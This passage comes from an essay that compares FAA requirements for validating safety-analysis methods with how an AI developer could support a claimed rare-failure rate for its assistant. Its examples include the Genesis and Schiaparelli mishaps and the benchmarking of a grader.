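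| Results at least as cautious as past mishaps and tests suggest | A demonstration that the method would have predicted known failures of earlier models |

The FAA reports that missing assumptions and weak justifications are a primary reason it finds methods unacceptable. It accepts that nobody can prove a list of assumptions is complete, but asks for at least those that a particular operation might violate. Such a list would catch some mistakes, but the Genesis engineers would probably never have thought to include the assumption that the switch was the right way up.

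The FAA advises against labels such as "high-fidelity" and asks instead for the bias of a simulation's predictions and how widely they scatter around the true values. To meet the same standard, an AI developer would have to replace "realistic" with a statement such as "forecasts were 20% too low on average, and nine in ten were within a factor of three".

Verification checks that the analysis follows its documented method, and validation checks that the model reflects the real system. Schiaparelli shows why both are necessary. Its software met its specification, but the simulated parachute did not behave like a real one. For the most critical software, the FAA wants a team independent of the developers to do the testing.

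The assistant's developer would struggle most with benchmarks. The FAA warns that a method with few or no relevant benchmarks has high uncertainty, and OpenAI's comparisons with real use don't cover failures nearly as rare as the assistant's limit. But the FAA also asks operators to benchmark a part of the model separately when the safety result depends critically on it. The developer could do the same by testing the grader on known dangerous answers, comparing the assumed outage rate with the database's records, and checking how often the assistant misreads real labels.

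Benchmarks also change, and the FAA may require an operator to account for new data that cast doubt on a method. The assistant's developer could similarly state in advance which discoveries would invalidate the claim, such as a single severe failure of a kind missing from the hazard list.
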